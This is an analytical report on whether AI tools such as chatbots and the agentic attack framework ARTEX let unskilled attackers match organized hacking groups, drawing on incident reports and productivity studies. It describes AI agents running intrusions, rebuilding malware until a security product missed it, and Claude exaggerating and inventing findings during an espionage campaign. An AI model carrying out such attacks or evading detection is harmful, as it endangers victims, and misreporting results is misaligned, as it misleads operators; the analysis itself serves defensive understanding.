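The models produced technically accurate commands, but when a victim's network differed from the plan, the operator couldn't work out why a step had failed or find another way. In notes, the operator recorded repeated failures and conceded that one victim's most important systems were well protected. Usually the operator gave up and moved on to an easier target. In several organizations, though, the operator captured the entire database of account credentials and targeted the backups, which attackers often do before deploying ransomware. AWS doesn't report any ransom demand.

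The number of firewalls is not that impressive, because Mirai had taken over far more devices ten years earlier by exploiting the same kind of carelessness. Anyone could run a copy of Mirai, but AI gave the firewall operator two things Mirai's users couldn't download, software that made sense of each victim's settings and a plan written for each network.

The operator could also ask a model for help when a plan failed, and at least once gave one a full description of a victim's network and asked how to get further. AWS doesn't say how good the answer was. The models of early 2026 may not have been good enough to help, or the operator may have left out important details, much as novices in the laboratory trials struggled to describe what had gone wrong.

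The operator also carelessly kept plans and stolen credentials unencrypted on a server that anyone could open, which is how Amazon learned so much. An equally unskilled but more careful attacker might have left no such record, so it's hard to know how typical this operator was.

### Organizations with a model

A state-sponsored Chinese group had given Claude a much larger role a few months earlier. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a well-resourced, professionally coordinated operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

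The group had built software that divided each intrusion into small tasks and gave them to copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Even if each job took Claude only one hour and the operator ten minutes, one person could have supervised six at once.

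AI seems to have given this group more labor rather than a new kind of ability. The group's tools were mostly standard ones that anyone can get. Guru and colleagues gave the campaign their maximum score of 100, although it used about 30 techniques and dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many. The software that joined the steps together set the campaign apart. The group also appears to have handed its access to other teams after the first break-in, which a lone attacker can't do.

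The main difficulty was that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so people had to check its results. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley worries that non-experts can't spot a model's errors in biology. Some of the checking here was easy, because anyone can test a password by trying it. Judging whether a stolen document is valuable takes more knowledge, and an intelligence service has people who can do it.

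Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups could "potentially" carry out attacks on this scale. The campaign doesn't show that, because the people who designed the software evidently knew how an intrusion works.

Established criminals were gaining too. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published by Google Threat Intelligence Group in May 2026, describes prominent criminals who had teamed up to attack many victims at once through a software flaw that the developers didn't know about. The flaw let an attacker skip the second login check, but only with a valid password. Google alerted the developers and may have stopped the attack before it began.

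Google has high confidence that an AI model helped find the flaw and write the code that exploited it. Google cites the style of the code, which included textbook explanations and an invented severity rating. The style is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw.

Google also saw a North Korean state group send thousands of repetitive requests to analyze known flaws and test ways of exploiting them, building a collection of exploits that would have been impractical to manage by hand. Both cases favor people who already know what to do with a flaw. But the attackers Google observed most often used AI as other people do, to look things up and solve problems.

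Google's September 2026 report describes a case that is harder to classify. A suspected profit-seeking attacker broke into an organization's cloud systems and assembled a set of AI agents there from a coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions. The agents stole thousands of credentials in under six hours and handled technical problems on their own, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* says that larger, better-resourced groups usually operate at this scale and speed. Neither outlet reports how skilled the attacker was beforehand or where the attacker got stuck.

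The six hours are striking, but getting more stolen credentials faster helps only if the attacker can also use them. The pair who attacked Uber had 100,000, so a lack of credentials wasn't what held them back.

### Recovering when a tool fails

By the summer of 2026, some attackers had got past the point where the firewall operator kept giving up. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When a security product recognized the operation's malware, AI agents altered and rebuilt it until the product no longer did, whereas a script kiddie whose borrowed tool stopped working once had to wait for someone to write a new one. People stepped in mainly to refine the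 process.

In the spring of 2026, a lone French-speaking hacktivist targeted 42 organizations, including European political parties and media, and got inside at least 14. The hacktivist used Claude to help write and debug code to exploit a previously undocumented flaw, and the code worked on at least four websites. The hacktivist also built a search service that exposed people affiliated with a political movement.

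This is probably the strongest case from the period for AI giving one person the abilities of a group. Anthropic presents it as AI turning "low-level" hacktivists into something like state-backed attackers. But the company says little about what this hacktivist could do without AI, and someone who organized a month-long campaign with custom software may already have been a competent programmer.

The same caution applies to another of the "small actors" in CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, a group that included two Chinese undergraduates. The group used Claude to look for unknown flaws around the clock and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month. The two students weren't novices. They were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

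Some criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, come closer to lacking the necessary knowledge. Anthropic found that they often didn't understand the networks they had broken into and left the details to AI. One affiliate stole more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. But the affiliates had an established way to turn stolen data into money, which is a large part of what a beginner lacks.

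Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, but its cases better support the narrower claim that a few people can now do the work of many. The company calls the cases atypical, and people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and collected the money. But none of these intrusions involved Anthropic's most capable models, so an amateur with access to one might do better than the firewall operator did.

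The Russian operation could recover from failure automatically because somebody had built a system to do that. The firewall operator, who struggled to fix a single failed step, could hardly have built one. In 2026, ready-made software such as ARTEX and Cairn began to give people like that operator much of the same automation.

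## Autonomous attack tools in 2026 and who used them

The operator who took over more than 600 firewalls in early 2026 could get commands and plans from AI models, but usually gave up when a step failed. An agentic attack framework does much of the work that this operator couldn't do. Given a target and a goal, it plans a first step, tries it and uses the result to choose the next one. If a step fails, it can change the attempt or switch to another route. It can also follow several routes at once and run overnight.

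Adjusting after a failure is probably the job that beginners most need help with. In December 2026 the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) listed rapid changes to failed requests among the common signs of an AI-run attack, along with fast decisions and the use of newly found credentials. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI of any kind.)

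Attackers who could build autonomous attack tools had them first. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (October 2026) calls the attackers who had begun moving from simple chatbot requests to AI agents "forward leaning adversaries", which suggests they were not beginners. ARTEX and similar tools made such systems available ready-made, but it is much less clear that beginners are the ones using them.

### From release to withdrawal

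A Chinese developer published ARTEX in July 2026, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). The developer said it was for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before a criminal does. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reports that the developer is a cybersecurity engineer. In September, ARTEX won a simulated-attack contest held by the Chinese technology company Baidu, according to IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026). Attackers had been using it since at least August.

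In late September, someone began using ARTEX against South Korean banks. After security companies identified the tool, its developer cited the misuse and withdrew it on October 8, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack* (2026). The developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with ARTEX and said there would be no more public versions.

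By then other people had copies, though estimates of how many differ widely. IntelFusions reports more than 12,000 forks, which are copies that others can change, and attributes the figure to research by the security company Wiz. Wiz's own *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) puts the number at "hundreds". The FBI estimates that ARTEX had collected 1,500 to 2,000 stars, which work like bookmarks, in its first ten weeks. Programmers usually star a project more often than they fork it, so 12,000 forks would be surprising, although news coverage might have prompted people to copy the code before it disappeared.

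Researchers have also counted the ARTEX consoles, the control panels for running the software, that were visible on the open internet. The FBI cites a count of more than 1,600 in early November. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports 8,427, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the withdrawal. The larger figure covers every console seen between June 1 and November 24, so it includes consoles that had already gone offline and may include some more than once if they changed address.

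Both figures are good evidence that ARTEX kept spreading after October 8, but they don't measure how many attackers there were or how skilled they were. ThreatRoundup notes that researchers and professional testers ran some of the consoles, and the news from South Korea must have led many of them to install ARTEX to study it. The counts also miss consoles inside private networks.

Modified versions of ARTEX spread too. On November 12, TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* reported that attackers were using one called AntiFox to steal credentials for cloud services. McCarthy and Ramati also list two separate tools of the same kind, Cairn and CyberStrikeAI, among those seen in real attacks. Zorz (2026), in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, reports that hackers with links to China have used CyberStrikeAI. So people who wanted such a tool would have had others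 even if every copy of ARTEX had vanished in October.

### What the FBI warned about

On November 13 the FBI warned that various attackers had used ARTEX around the world against banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and many other kinds of organization. It wrote that the tool lets people "with minimal technical expertise" conduct complex operations against many targets at once, and that some intrusions had gone from first targeting to administrator-level access in under three hours.

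The three-hour figure comes from Microsoft's investigation of Storm-0940, an established hacking group aligned with the Chinese state, so those two statements together do not show that beginners have been taking over networks that quickly. The FBI cites the same source for this figure as for the group's attack on ConnectWise, which makes software for managing computer systems.

The FBI called two campaigns notable, the ConnectWise attack and the attacks on South Korean finance. There is no proof that a beginner carried out either. The FBI's statement about minimal expertise therefore looks like a judgment about what the tool makes possible. Later in the alert, the FBI cites other organizations' research for the same point. The judgment may still be right, and the FBI may know of unpublished cases.

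The FBI first wrote in the alert that the ConnectWise attack "enabled access to" more than 2,250 tenants, which are separate customer accounts in a shared cloud service. Six days later, Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduced a version in which the attack had instead "resulted in attempted sign-ins to" that many tenants.

Microsoft's original wording could refer to either attempted sign-ins or break-ins. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, quotes the company saying that the group used ARTEX to "reach more than 2,250 tenants at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute". Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* took this to mean attempted sign-ins. That reading is more likely correct, because it matches the later version of the alert and Microsoft said that most of the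 group's targeting had failed. The 2,250 figure is therefore a poor estimate of the number of victims.

The alert came out during a run of outages at Microsoft 365, American banks and the US air traffic authority, and this timing also encouraged people to mistakenly blame ARTEX for them. Officials had not linked any of the outages to ARTEX, according to Newsweek's *What Is ARTEX?* (2026).

On December 5 the FBI extended its warning to AI attack tools in general and called ARTEX one example of a broader shift toward largely automated attacks. It added that attackers had targeted governments and law enforcement. ThreatRoundup notes that the FBI didn't name any victims or say how many incidents there were, and that people still choose the targets and supervise the software. The announcement gives organizations good reason to improve their defenses, but it adds little to what is known about who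 the attackers are.

### State groups

The best-documented users of ARTEX are two groups linked to the Chinese state. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the ConnectWise attack to Storm-0940, a group that has been active since 2021 and usually steals data. Greig reports that since September the group had broken into organizations in government, defense, finance, energy and other fields. Most of its attempts failed, but Microsoft found that it had gained lasting privileged access at many organizations in a short time.

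Some of Microsoft's figures make the speed look less impressive. The company counted more than 111,000 failed sign-in attempts on October 11, and 48 accounts had more than 1,000 failures each. Nearly 98% of the campaign's activity ended in a response that the account was locked, so the software mostly kept trying locked accounts and adapted little to failure. A person would probably have stopped much sooner, but pointless attempts take an automated attacker very little effort.

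The group also had to choose the software's targets. IntelFusions describes attempts in October to break into several other software suppliers, and notes that a breach at one supplier can give attackers a way into all its customers. Choosing such targets takes some understanding of how companies depend on each other. A beginner could learn this from a news article, but a group that has stolen data for five years also knows what to do with so many customers' files.

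The second group is Vapor Panda, which CrowdStrike has tracked since 2021. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes the group's campaign against high-value targets. Kapko's *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026) reports that the campaign began on October 17 and targeted more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries. These organizations included foreign ministries, a European country's presidency and American companies in the defense, nuclear and semiconductor industries.

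Reports give two very different figures for how many of these attacks worked. CrowdStrike told Kapko that it had confirmed break-ins, or had moderate confidence that they occurred, at about 70% of the targets, or roughly 140. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike had confirmed activity after the initial break-in at only nine. Both can be correct, because the first figure covers break-ins and the second covers what attackers did once inside. But the 140 includes break-ins that CrowdStrike hasn't confirmed, and the nine may be too low if the company couldn't see what happened at other victims.

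Even if all 140 break-ins were real, they would average about 13 a day over 11 days, slightly fewer than the 15 firewalls a day that the operator with low to medium skill took over in early 2026. The number of break-ins is therefore a poor measure of skill. The two campaigns differed much more in their choice of victims. The firewall operator took over whatever had a weak password, while Vapor Panda pursued governments and companies that matter to Beijing.

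CrowdStrike thinks that ARTEX let a small team pursue more targets than it could have by hand, while the group's mission stayed the same. A person directed the agents and stepped in to steer them. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that human attackers typically issue up to 40 commands an hour, and that with ARTEX they could issue more than 1,500, nearly forty times as many. Useful work probably increased by much less if Vapor Panda's agents wasted even a fraction of the effort that Storm-0940's did.

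Meyers also said that CrowdStrike had seen about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, with one day left in the month. Some of the rise may reflect better detection, because defenders learned in early October what to look for. The counts also don't distinguish new attackers from existing ones who had changed their tools.

### Thieves and opportunists

The attacker who targeted South Korean financial firms is closer to a lone amateur than either state group is. Campaigns from late September to early October affected at least five lenders. In *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), CrowdStrike confirmed data theft and judged with moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money.

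The FBI says the attacker took data from about 67,000 people. Two banks account for nearly all of them. Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, gives 25,000 for Shinhan Bank and 40,000 for Yegaram Savings Bank. The much larger KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank reported 89, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*. These differences may mean the attacker took whatever was easy to reach, but the numbers alone can't establish that.

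CrowdStrike found records of the user asking an AI tool to write a security researcher's résumé that included results from the hacking. The résumé gave an age of 26, but Lee reports that the user had first entered a birth date that would make the person 19. The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026) adds that a username in the request also appeared in earlier research on software flaws and in a suspected attack on a Chinese payment company. CrowdStrike said it couldn't definitively identify the attacker, and the South Korean police had not decided whether they were looking for one person or an organized group.

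If the details are genuine, the attacker was young and perhaps alone but had done this kind of work before. The attacker would then be a skilled individual with no organization rather than a beginner. The details may be false, though, since someone who changes their age in a résumé may have changed other things.

The attacker also asked an AI model for help finding online groups that buy stolen South Korean data. However skilled, the attacker apparently lacked the contacts that an established criminal group would already have. AI could therefore help a competent hacker without an organization with the business side of crime, which is a different benefit from the one the FBI described. The request doesn't show that the attacker found buyers or sold the data.

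*FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) summarizes a November 13 Amazon report on larger criminal operations. Amazon found several separate groups with links to China using ARTEX. In one operation, thieves stole credentials for AI services and used them to pay for the AI that searched for more credentials. Another operation targeted cryptocurrency exchanges and used deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people, to get past identity checks.

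The credential theft could narrow the gap between amateurs and organizations, because running AI agents costs money and amateurs usually have little. An operation that steals its computing power needs little money beyond what it takes to start. But Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, described such operations as sustained and as having several objectives, which sounds more like a criminal business than a beginner's first attempt.

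The opportunists McCarthy and Ramati describe are the users most likely to include beginners. Wiz was tracking about a dozen campaigns in November. In one, between late October and mid-November, a single operator tried to get into more than a dozen organizations by whatever means might work, though Wiz was more confident for some victims than for others that the same operator was responsible. Many attempts failed, but at least one led deep into a victim's systems.

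McCarthy and Ramati warn against treating everything done with ARTEX as the work of one attacker, because many unrelated people use it. They also report that companies had disclosed another 20 related incidents in the three weeks after Wiz described nine in October, and that requests for help from Wiz's incident team had tripled. These increases don't necessarily mean that there were more attackers, because one person can run several campaigns at the same time.

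### How many were shown to be unskilled

For some of these users there is evidence of skill, and for others there is hardly any evidence in either direction.

| User | Reported by | Organization | Evidence about skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940 | Microsoft | State-aligned group | Active since 2021 |
| Vapor Panda | CrowdStrike | Small team in a state-backed group | Known since 2021 |
| Attacker on South Korean finance | CrowdStrike | Perhaps one person | Possible earlier research on software flaws |
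| Thieves of AI credentials | Greig, from Amazon | One or more criminal groups | Sustained operation that paid for itself |
| Opportunists | McCarthy and Ramati | Many unrelated operators | Careless, but skill unknown |

None of this evidence shows that a beginner used one of these tools to do something they couldn't have done otherwise. But the lack of such cases counts less against the FBI's claim than it might seem to, because published reports don't cover a random sample of users. Security companies have more reason to investigate an attack on a foreign ministry than a failed attack on a furniture shop.

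As an invented example, suppose ARTEX has 900 beginners and 100 professionals among its malicious users. If 1% of the beginners and 20% of the professionals each do something that leads to a detailed public report, there would be nine reports about beginners and 20 about professionals. Professionals would be a tenth of the users, but over two thirds of the reports would be about them. The reports would still be a fair guide to who did the serious damage, which is arguably the more important question.

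Direct evidence of an unskilled user would resemble what Anthropic found about the North Korean IT workers, who held engineering jobs but asked Claude about very basic things. For ARTEX, that evidence would be records of someone who needed elementary steps explained but still broke into a well-defended network. Such records exist for some attacks. McCarthy and Ramati used an operator's leaked logs to reconstruct one attack from both sides, and CrowdStrike found the South Korean attacker's sessions because the attacker had left them on an open server.

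Even good logs can mislead investigators about an attacker's skill. With older tools, investigators could judge skill partly by the commands an attacker used, but now the software writes them. An expert who lets the agents run may leave almost the same record as a beginner who can't do anything else. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told ITPro that all attackers have probably benefited from AI by now, so signs of AI in an attack no longer narrow down who was responsible.

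### Noisy attacks and careless users

Many ARTEX users behave like amateurs. McCarthy and Ramati describe conspicuous attacks in which the software floods a target with attempts and labels its own activity as a test. They also found that many operators had left their consoles open to anyone. Professionals have strong reasons to avoid both mistakes, since conspicuous attacks alert the victim and an open console can give investigators the whole record of the crime.

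But the noise comes mainly from the software. Storm-0940 caused more than 111,000 failed sign-ins in a day, and nobody considers it a group of beginners. The FBI also describes noise as a general feature of ARTEX, which attackers can tolerate because the software may finish before defenders can organize a response. So a noisy attack suggests that the attacker used a tool like this, but gives almost no indication of how much they knew.

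An open console is somewhat better evidence, because the user is responsible for protecting it. Still, some of this carelessness is just leaving the default settings unchanged, which experienced people also do when they are in a hurry. The firewall operator and the South Korean attacker both left records in the open, though they seem to have had rather different levels of skill. Someone attacking a dozen organizations may also not care about being noticed, particularly if they live where arrest is unlikely.

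The number of unrelated operators is probably the best reason to think that beginners are among them. Thousands of people may have run a tool that anyone can direct in ordinary language, and some of them very likely had little training. For decades, such people have used whatever free software was available, and there is no obvious reason they would ignore this tool. Nobody has measured how far their attacks get.

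### Old weaknesses, new users

Meyers's view that these tools add speed and scale but no new kinds of attack fits the FBI's advice. The FBI says AI-run attacks link several minor mistakes in how a victim has set up its systems, often in neglected places such as websites for suppliers. A skilled human attacker could find and combine the same mistakes, so the tools don't appear to go beyond what experts can do.

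This is reassuring for defenders, who already know how to fix these mistakes, but it leaves the question about beginners open because Meyers was comparing ARTEX with what experts do. For a beginner, combining several minor weaknesses into a serious break-in would be entirely new.

Speed can also make up for a lack of skill, at least for an attacker who doesn't care which organizations he breaks into. Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of working against any one organization, independent of the others. Someone who attacks ten organizations by hand has about an 18% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.98^10). Someone with no more skill whose software attacks 200 has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.98^200). Attacking more organizations doesn't help a spy who needs documents from one particular ministry, whose chance stays at 2% unless repeated attempts improve it.

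So Meyers's distinction between new abilities and speed is less sharp than it sounds, because enough speed makes an opportunist's very unlikely success nearly certain. The true chance of at least one success would be lower than 98%, since the outcomes won't be independent in practice. Organizations that fix a given weakness will all resist the same attack.

Like the users of Mirai and rented ransomware, ARTEX's users depend on someone else's skill, here a cybersecurity engineer's. But renters of ransomware still had to break into the victim's network, which ARTEX is supposed to do for its users.

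That dependence could become a problem for beginners as defenders adapt. The developer stopped updating ARTEX in October, so users need either the skill to change it themselves or someone else to do it. AntiFox and other versions suggest that some people are willing to do this work. An amateur can benefit from it without joining a group but has to wait for someone to publish the changes, while a state team can make them itself.

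## Who gains more from the same tools

An amateur and a state team can run the same copy of ARTEX, but which gains more depends on what one counts. Suppose a project has five steps that must all succeed, and an amateur has a 40% chance at each step while an organized group has an 80% chance. If AI doubles the odds at every step for both, the amateur's odds rise from 2:3 to 4:3, a 57% chance, and the group's rise from 4:1 to 8:1, an 89% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing the project is the chance per step raised to the fifth power.

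| | Amateur | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finishing without AI | 1.0% | 33% |
| Chance of finishing with AI | 6.1% | 55% |
| Relative gain | 6 times | 1.7 times |
| Absolute gain | 5 points | 23 points |
| Number of attempts | 1,000 | 10 |
| Expected successes without AI | 10 | 3.3 |
| Expected successes with AI | 61 | 5.5 |

The amateur gains more in relative terms, and the group gains more in absolute terms. Amateurs also account for nearly all the extra successes, but only because the example has a hundred times as many amateurs as groups. With these numbers, amateurs add more successes than groups do if they make at least five attempts for each group attempt.

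Counting successful attacks treats them as equally harmful, which they rarely are. AI adds 51 successes by amateurs and about two by groups, so groups would still account for most of the added harm if each of their successes did more than about 22 times as much damage as an amateur's.

The assumption that the steps are independent matters even more. Suppose instead that anyone who manages one step manages all five. AI then raises the amateurs' success rate from 40% to 57% and the groups' from 80% to 89%, so amateurs have the larger absolute gain as well. Real projects probably fall between these two cases. In Active Site's trial, about twice as many people finished the core sequence as would be expected if its hardest steps were independent.

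AI may also help with only four of the five steps. In that case, the amateur succeeds 4.3% of the time and the group 50%. If a much better model gives anyone a 90% chance at each of those four steps, the amateur succeeds 26% of the time and the group 52%. The group is then twice as likely to succeed as the amateur, down from 32 times without AI, and the remaining gap is entirely due to the step that AI can't help with. If that step is one that amateurs almost never manage, such as turning billions in stolen cryptocurrency into spendable money, the amateur still has almost no chance.

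### Gains at ordinary work

The example also assumes that AI doubles the odds for everyone. Most of the evidence on whether AI helps weak and strong performers equally comes from ordinary jobs, and it is mixed.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the best agents became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. In an earlier version, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) estimated the gain for nov ​ices and low-skilled agents at 34%, and found signs that the assistant had spread the best agents' practices to the others. During outages, agents who had used the assistant still worked faster than they had before using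 it, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026).

This finding supports Brent and McKelvey's argument, since a model gave newcomers know-how that people used to pick up on the job. But support agents produce a large written record of what works, and people who handle dangerous organisms mostly don't.

A trial in Kenya had nearly the opposite result. In a five-month experiment with 640 entrepreneurs, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave some of them a business assistant based on GPT-4. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the published version of the study, reports no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. Entrepreneurs who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, and those who had been doing well may have done over 15% better. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed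 in which advice they chose to follow.

The Kenyan trial is probably the better guide to how AI would affect someone planning an attack alone. A support agent deals with one customer's problem at a time, in a company that has already made the big decisions, whereas an entrepreneur has to decide what to try next and may wait weeks to find out whether it worked. The result also fits the argument that novices can't tell good advice from bad. In the five-step example, if AI doubles the amateur's odds at four steps but bad advice halves them at the fifth, the amateur's chance of finishing rises from 1.0% to 2.7%. It would rise to 6.1% if AI doubled the odds at all five.

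*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) suggests that task difficulty explains part of the disagreement. AI helped less skilled workers most on simple tasks, but could lead to more errors on complex tasks that need judgment. Experiments with management consultants fit this pattern. On tasks that GPT-4 could handle, the weaker half of consultants improved by about 43% and the stronger half by 17%. On a task it couldn't handle, consultants who used it were 19% less likely to get the right answer.

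Difficulty doesn't explain everything, because studies of the same occupation also disagree. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) describes field experiments with 4,867 software developers, in which an AI assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with larger effects among the less experienced. It also describes a study of more than 160,000 developers in which the gains were concentrated among the experienced. The experiments are better evidence of cause and effect, but they took place at large firms, where even the least experienced developers were good enough to get hired.

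Cruces and colleagues ran an experiment outside any firm to include a wider range of people. They gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve in writing, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Without AI, people with more education outscored those with less by 0.55 standard deviations. AI cut that gap by about three quarters, to 0.14. People who relied heavily on the assistant did well even if they put in little effort.

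Cruces and colleagues then took the assistant away and asked about the same problem. The less educated participants kept part of their gain, but the gap between more and less educated participants who had used AI widened again to 0.20. A lasting gap matters less to an attacker who always has a model available than to one who has to act quickly without it. The task was also short, and everything needed to solve it was on the screen. These conditions are close to the best case for an unskilled person with a chatbot, and quite unlike a project that takes months.

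Both sets of results could be right. Cruces and colleagues mention a model by Benzell and Myers (2026) in which AI's effect on inequality depends on its abilities and on how strongly workers' skills at different tasks are correlated. Similarly, in the five-step example, the amateur's absolute gain overtakes the group's when skills at the steps are perfectly correlated. The effect in Benzell and Myers's model can also reverse as AI improves, so a finding that strong performers gain more from GPT-4 might not hold for its successors.

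Experts may sometimes do better without AI. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that AI disrupted top performers' work. An expert who notices this can stop using AI for those tasks, so such losses should have little effect on estimates of what skilled attackers can do.

How well people use a language model may matter more than whether they are novices or experts. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), people studied a technical subject with either traditional resources or a language model. Skill at getting useful answers from the model, filtering them and checking them predicted who gained from it, but grades and prior knowledge did not. People with a lot of this skill gained far more than average, while those with little gained hardly anything or did worse. Giving participants maps of the main concepts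 made the results more even.

An amateur with this skill could gain more than a professional without it. But an organization needs only a few people who have it and can have them write instructions for everyone else, much as Boko Haram's AI units did for its fighters. A lone amateur who lacks the skill has to develop it.

### Novices and experts on the same programs

In cybersecurity, *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) directly compared 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Defenders do this to understand malicious software, and attackers do it to look for flaws. Each participant analyzed two programs and had AI help with one of them, chosen at random. The researchers scored the participants' written explanations out of eight and divided the score by the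 minutes taken.

Novices scored 0.04 points a minute without AI and 0.07 with it, an improvement of about 98% based on the unrounded scores. Experts averaged about 0.08 without AI and barely improved with it. Basque and colleagues found no significant difference between novices with AI and experts, whether or not the experts used it, and concluded that AI had brought the novices up to the experts' level.

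That conclusion is a little too strong. With so few people, the study could easily miss a real difference, and several of the same researchers later made the general point that a test for differences can't show that two groups are equal. The paper also gives the novices' rate without AI as 0.06 in one place, which would reduce the improvement to about 17%. The 0.06 is roughly halfway between 0.04 and 0.07, so it may be an average over both conditions.

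The novices had two years of experience on average, compared with six for the experts, and the researchers mainly looked for people who had already used language models for this kind of work. So the study shows what AI does for junior analysts, not complete beginners. Someone who has never looked inside a program might gain more, because they have more to learn, or less, because they might not know what to ask.

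AI was also least reliable at finding vulnerabilities, the task where an attacker would most want help. It recognized standard algorithms well, but its false claims hindered some experts, particularly on that task. The participants used models from 2024 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Newer models can do the same exercises without a person. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) ran nine models five times on each of the same two programs. A model passed if they could rule out that it was more than one point worse than the best human group from the earlier study. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 passed on both programs, and the other six did well less consistently.

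If a model can do a whole task as well as the best people, a novice and an expert can both hand it the task and get the same result. The novice then gains more on every measure, provided the novice doesn't interfere. Zhang and colleagues' participants in biology often interfered, since they scored lower with AI than the best model did alone.

However, the two programs in these exercises were small. Doria and colleagues estimate that between 2% and 39% of real programs, depending on the type, would be too large for a model that can take in a million tokens (pieces of text) at once. An expert can decide which parts of a large program are worth examining, but a novice has to rely on the model to choose well.

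Hands-on biology has no equally direct comparison, because Active Site's trial included only novices. The closest written test, OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4, found larger gains for PhDs than for students, the opposite of the cybersecurity result, though neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI's participants had to write plans for a long project, while Basque and colleagues' participants had to explain one program in about an hour. As in the workplace studies, then, weaker performers seem to gain most when the task is short and well defined.

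### What the Binance thieves had besides skill

Attackers would still differ greatly even if a model gave them all equal skill. On October 29, 2026, thieves took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, in what may be the largest financial theft ever. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea rejected the accusation.

AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars, gives the timeline from Binance's report. In June, an employee on the team that develops Binance's cryptocurrency wallets downloaded software that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the team. In September, they got into a second engineer's computer through a fake job interview. On October 20, they used that computer and an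 AI tool belonging to Binance to take control of two wallet developers' systems, then waited nine days before taking any money.

Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were*, describes how the attackers staged the job offer. A supposed project director approached the engineer on a real job site. The attackers also used an "HR representative", the "CEO" of a company that didn't exist, and a social media account with personal photos and videos. Binance called the approach more advanced and deceptive than any it had seen before.

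It is unclear how much the thieves' own AI contributed. Constantin (2026) reports in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. Landymore wonders whether AI produced the photos and videos, but nobody has established that it did. Security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that Binance's AI tool was the only novelty and that the other steps needed no AI. If Segal is right, the case provides little evidence of how much AI helps attackers, but it is useful for understanding what a skilled attacker needs besides skill.

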